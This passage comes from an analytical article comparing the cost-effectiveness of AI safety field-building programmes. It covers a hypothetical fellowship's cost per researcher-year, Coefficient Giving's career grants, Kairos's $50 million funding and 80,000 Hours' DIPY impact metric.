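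The comparison between $69,000 and $80,000 is unfair to the fellowship in one respect, because only the $69,000 excludes research that would have happened anyway. If half of the existing researchers would have found another funder, each additional year of their work costs $160,000.

The comparison is also unfair to existing researchers, because the $80,000 includes their pay but the $69,000 does not include the new researchers' pay. If the same funder later pays the new researchers $80,000 a year, and discounts those payments at the same rate as the research, the full cost is about $149,000 per researcher-year. The fellowship is cheaper than funding existing researchers only if someone else pays for at least 86% of the later work.

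Holton and Yagudin therefore thought the answer depended on who pays the new researcher. They estimated base salaries at private companies at $200,000 to $300,000 in 2024, and total pay at OpenAI or Anthropic at up to $1 million, including shares. A graduate who takes such a job brings in far more outside money than the training cost. If the original funder has to pay instead, training the researcher is worthwhile only if their project is better than the best unfunded one.

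They also pointed out that nobody was working on many research questions, which could mean that the field was short of people or money. If money is the constraint, training more people won't help. Holton guessed that new researchers were worth more than extra funding for established ones. That guess seems more likely to be right now that Coefficient Giving's spending in this area has grown so much.

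The $80,000 is also out of date. MATS's stipend for summer 2027 is equivalent to at least $83,000 a year, and its computing budget to another $104,000, for a total of about $187,000. Nonprofit salaries are also above $80,000, though the available figures are for field-building rather than research. Kairos advertised generalist jobs in 2026 at $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

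If a year of an existing researcher's work costs $187,000, the fellowship is cheaper as long as its funder pays for less than about 63% of the new researchers' later work. If higher stipends also raise the fellowship's cost to $60,000 per fellow, that threshold falls to about 45%.

### How Coefficient Giving judges career programmes

In 2026, Coefficient Giving ran its first open call for programmes that help people into high-impact careers. The call was much broader than AI safety, and global health was the most common focus among grants aimed at particular causes. According to Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), 474 organisations applied and 28 will share $13.1 million.

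The most common grants went to career advice and fellowship programmes linked to effective altruism, in countries such as Sweden, France and Poland. Coefficient Giving judged these by how many high-impact career transitions they could bring about for a given cost.

This measure is easier to calculate than researcher-years, but it leaves out how long people stay, how much sooner they start and whom they displace. The invented fellowship costs $200,000 per transition if only the 20 added researchers count, and $57,000 if all 70 count. The announcement doesn't explain how Coefficient Giving decides which transitions a programme caused. Its careers team hopes to support more than 1,000 career changes a year within three to five years, but says how much to value each kind is an open question.

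The announcement also reports an average social benefit of about $5,500 for every dollar spent. This benefit is measured in Coefficient Giving's own unit, the $CG, which *Cost-Effectiveness* defines as the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500, so the reported return is equivalent to giving that person $55 for every dollar spent. A year of healthy life counts as $CG 100,000, so the same return is also equivalent to one healthy year for about $18.

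The careers grants average almost three times the minimum return Coefficient Giving normally requires, which is 2,000-fold, or one healthy year for $50. That average covers about 85% of the recommended grants and gives larger grants more weight. Coefficient Giving calls the estimates early and uncertain. It also accepts a 10% chance of a 30,000-fold return as readily as a near-certain 3,000-fold return, so a few grants with a small chance of a very large return could account for much of the average.

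A funder could apply the same bar to the invented fellowship. To meet it at $69,000 each, a researcher-year would have to be worth nearly 1,400 years of healthy life. If eight billion people would each lose 40 healthy years in an AI catastrophe, one researcher-year would have to lower the risk by about four in a billion. In the pessimistic case, the required reduction would be about 24 in a billion.

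A funder who thinks a year of research lowers the risk by one in a million would approve the grant in all three cases, while one who thinks it lowers the risk by one in a trillion would reject it in all three. Since nobody has measured the true figure, an absolute bar does little to separate good fellowships from bad ones. Comparing AI safety programmes with each other is more informative, because the unknown value of a researcher-year cancels out.

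Coefficient Giving describes its methods as most developed for global health and wellbeing. Its *How Open Phil uses back-of-the-envelope calculations for GHW* (2025) announced a staff guide to rough estimates, with templates and sample calculations, but the guide is for that area. Coefficient Giving may skip the full calculation for grants that are very small or hard to model.

Kidd says Coefficient Giving has analysed MATS in detail but has not published the results. He thinks the funder's grantmakers may well judge such programmes better than an independent evaluator could, because doing so requires technical knowledge and a view on strategic questions that specialists disagree about. Others replied that choosing grants and measuring impact are different skills, and that few people in AI safety have trained in measurement.

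One of them wanted Coefficient Giving to publish its estimates for grants above $10 million, even rough ones. Even publishing just the share of MATS fellows who would have entered the field anyway would help outsiders judge whether the programme is closer to the $42,000 or the $132,000 in the table above.

### The evidence behind Kairos's $50 million

The public evidence for Coefficient Giving's two-year, $50 million commitment to Kairos comes mainly from Kairos itself. Kairos counted roughly 80 placements in what it calls a "shallow retrospective". It considers the count conservative because staff counted only placements at organisations they regarded as committed to the mission. It gives no number for the share of these people it brought into the field.

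The $50 million pays for future work, while the 80 placements came from programmes funded by earlier budgets, so dividing one by the other would not give the cost per placement. Kairos does not say how much those programmes cost, so its announcement is not enough to calculate a past cost per placement.

To match the invented fellowship's $69,000 per researcher-year, Kairos would need to produce about 730 researcher-years with the new money. Under the same assumptions about careers and displacement, and without counting speed-up, it would have to add about 340 researchers to the field. That is more than four times the 80 people it has placed so far, some of whom would have entered the field anyway.

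Growth on that scale is possible. SPAR has quintupled since Kairos adopted it, and the number of student organisers in Kairos's Pathfinder programme has risen from 15 a semester to over 100. Many recent participants have also had little time to find jobs. But Kairos grew by keeping the cost of each extra participant low, and it now plans to hire more staff and be less strict about limiting expenses such as computing, so the cost per participant will probably rise.

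Much of the money will also pay for work with no track record at Kairos, including an incubator and a team for short-term projects. Kairos calls these bets. The 80 placements are little evidence of whether they will succeed. Even if they do, an estimate in researcher-years would leave out part of the benefit, because Kairos is putting more emphasis on people who build organisations.

Kairos estimates that roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder participants take five to nine months to start having an impact. The estimate covers only these participants, so a funder who used it as the delay for everyone would expect the research to begin too early.

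### Counting in peak years

To measure the career changes it had caused, 80,000 Hours adopted a different unit in 2019, the discounted impact-adjusted peak year (DIPY). Unlike a researcher-year, a DIPY measures the value of work rather than the time spent on it, and it covers policy and management as well as research. The evaluator discounts later years, weights the work by its expected impact and expresses the result in years at peak productivity.

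Suppose someone works for three years, at 50%, 75% and then 100% of their peak productivity. With a 20% annual discount, that is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.64 = 1.74 discounted peak years. If the evaluator gives the job twice the impact of the reference job, the total is about 3.5. If there was a 70% chance that the person would have made the change anyway, about 1 remains. The three researcher-years count as about one DIPY, but an evaluator who considered the job more important could easily have counted three. A cost per DIPY is therefore not comparable with the fellowship's $69,000.

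The unit replaced a points system in which 80,000 Hours scored each career change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how likely the change would have been without its help and how much it increased the person's impact. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, later asked some of the people with the highest-scoring changes in more detail what they would have done otherwise. Several gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had claimed.

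According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, Cotra estimated that the organization had overstated its impact on these changes by a factor of two in its 2018 evaluation. Five changes worth 100 points or more did not meet the stricter standard that followed. A similar correction to the invented fellowship would cut its added researchers from 20 to 10 and raise the cost per researcher-year from $69,000 to $101,000. The cost would less than double because the other 10 people would still benefit from the speed-up.

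The old evaluation had also overvalued speed-ups because it did not properly account for what people would have learned in the meantime. Someone who starts six months sooner gains half a year of research, but if they miss experience that would have made them 5% more productive over the next 3.6 discounted years, they lose 0.18 of a year, leaving a net gain of 0.32 of a year.

Judging what would have happened otherwise was still difficult with the newer unit. Producing the estimates took hundreds of hours, and raters often disagreed. 80,000 Hours calls the estimates very rough and puts little weight on them.

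80,000 Hours also developed a simpler count of people who took a different job or course and had at least a 30% chance of not doing so without its help. Its 2022 user survey found 266 such people. 80,000 Hours caused about 80 of these changes if the chance was exactly 30% for each person, and all 266 if no one would have made the change without its help.

For everyday decisions, 80,000 Hours has relied partly on quicker measures, such as the time people spend with its content. Such measures can mislead when an organisation pays for attention. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on online advertising and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and the results generally met or exceeded its expectations. In 2025 it analysed whether the ads were reaching the people most likely to have a large impact, and found the ads less cost-effective than it wanted. It decided to cut its annual marketing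 budget from about $3 million to $1 million.
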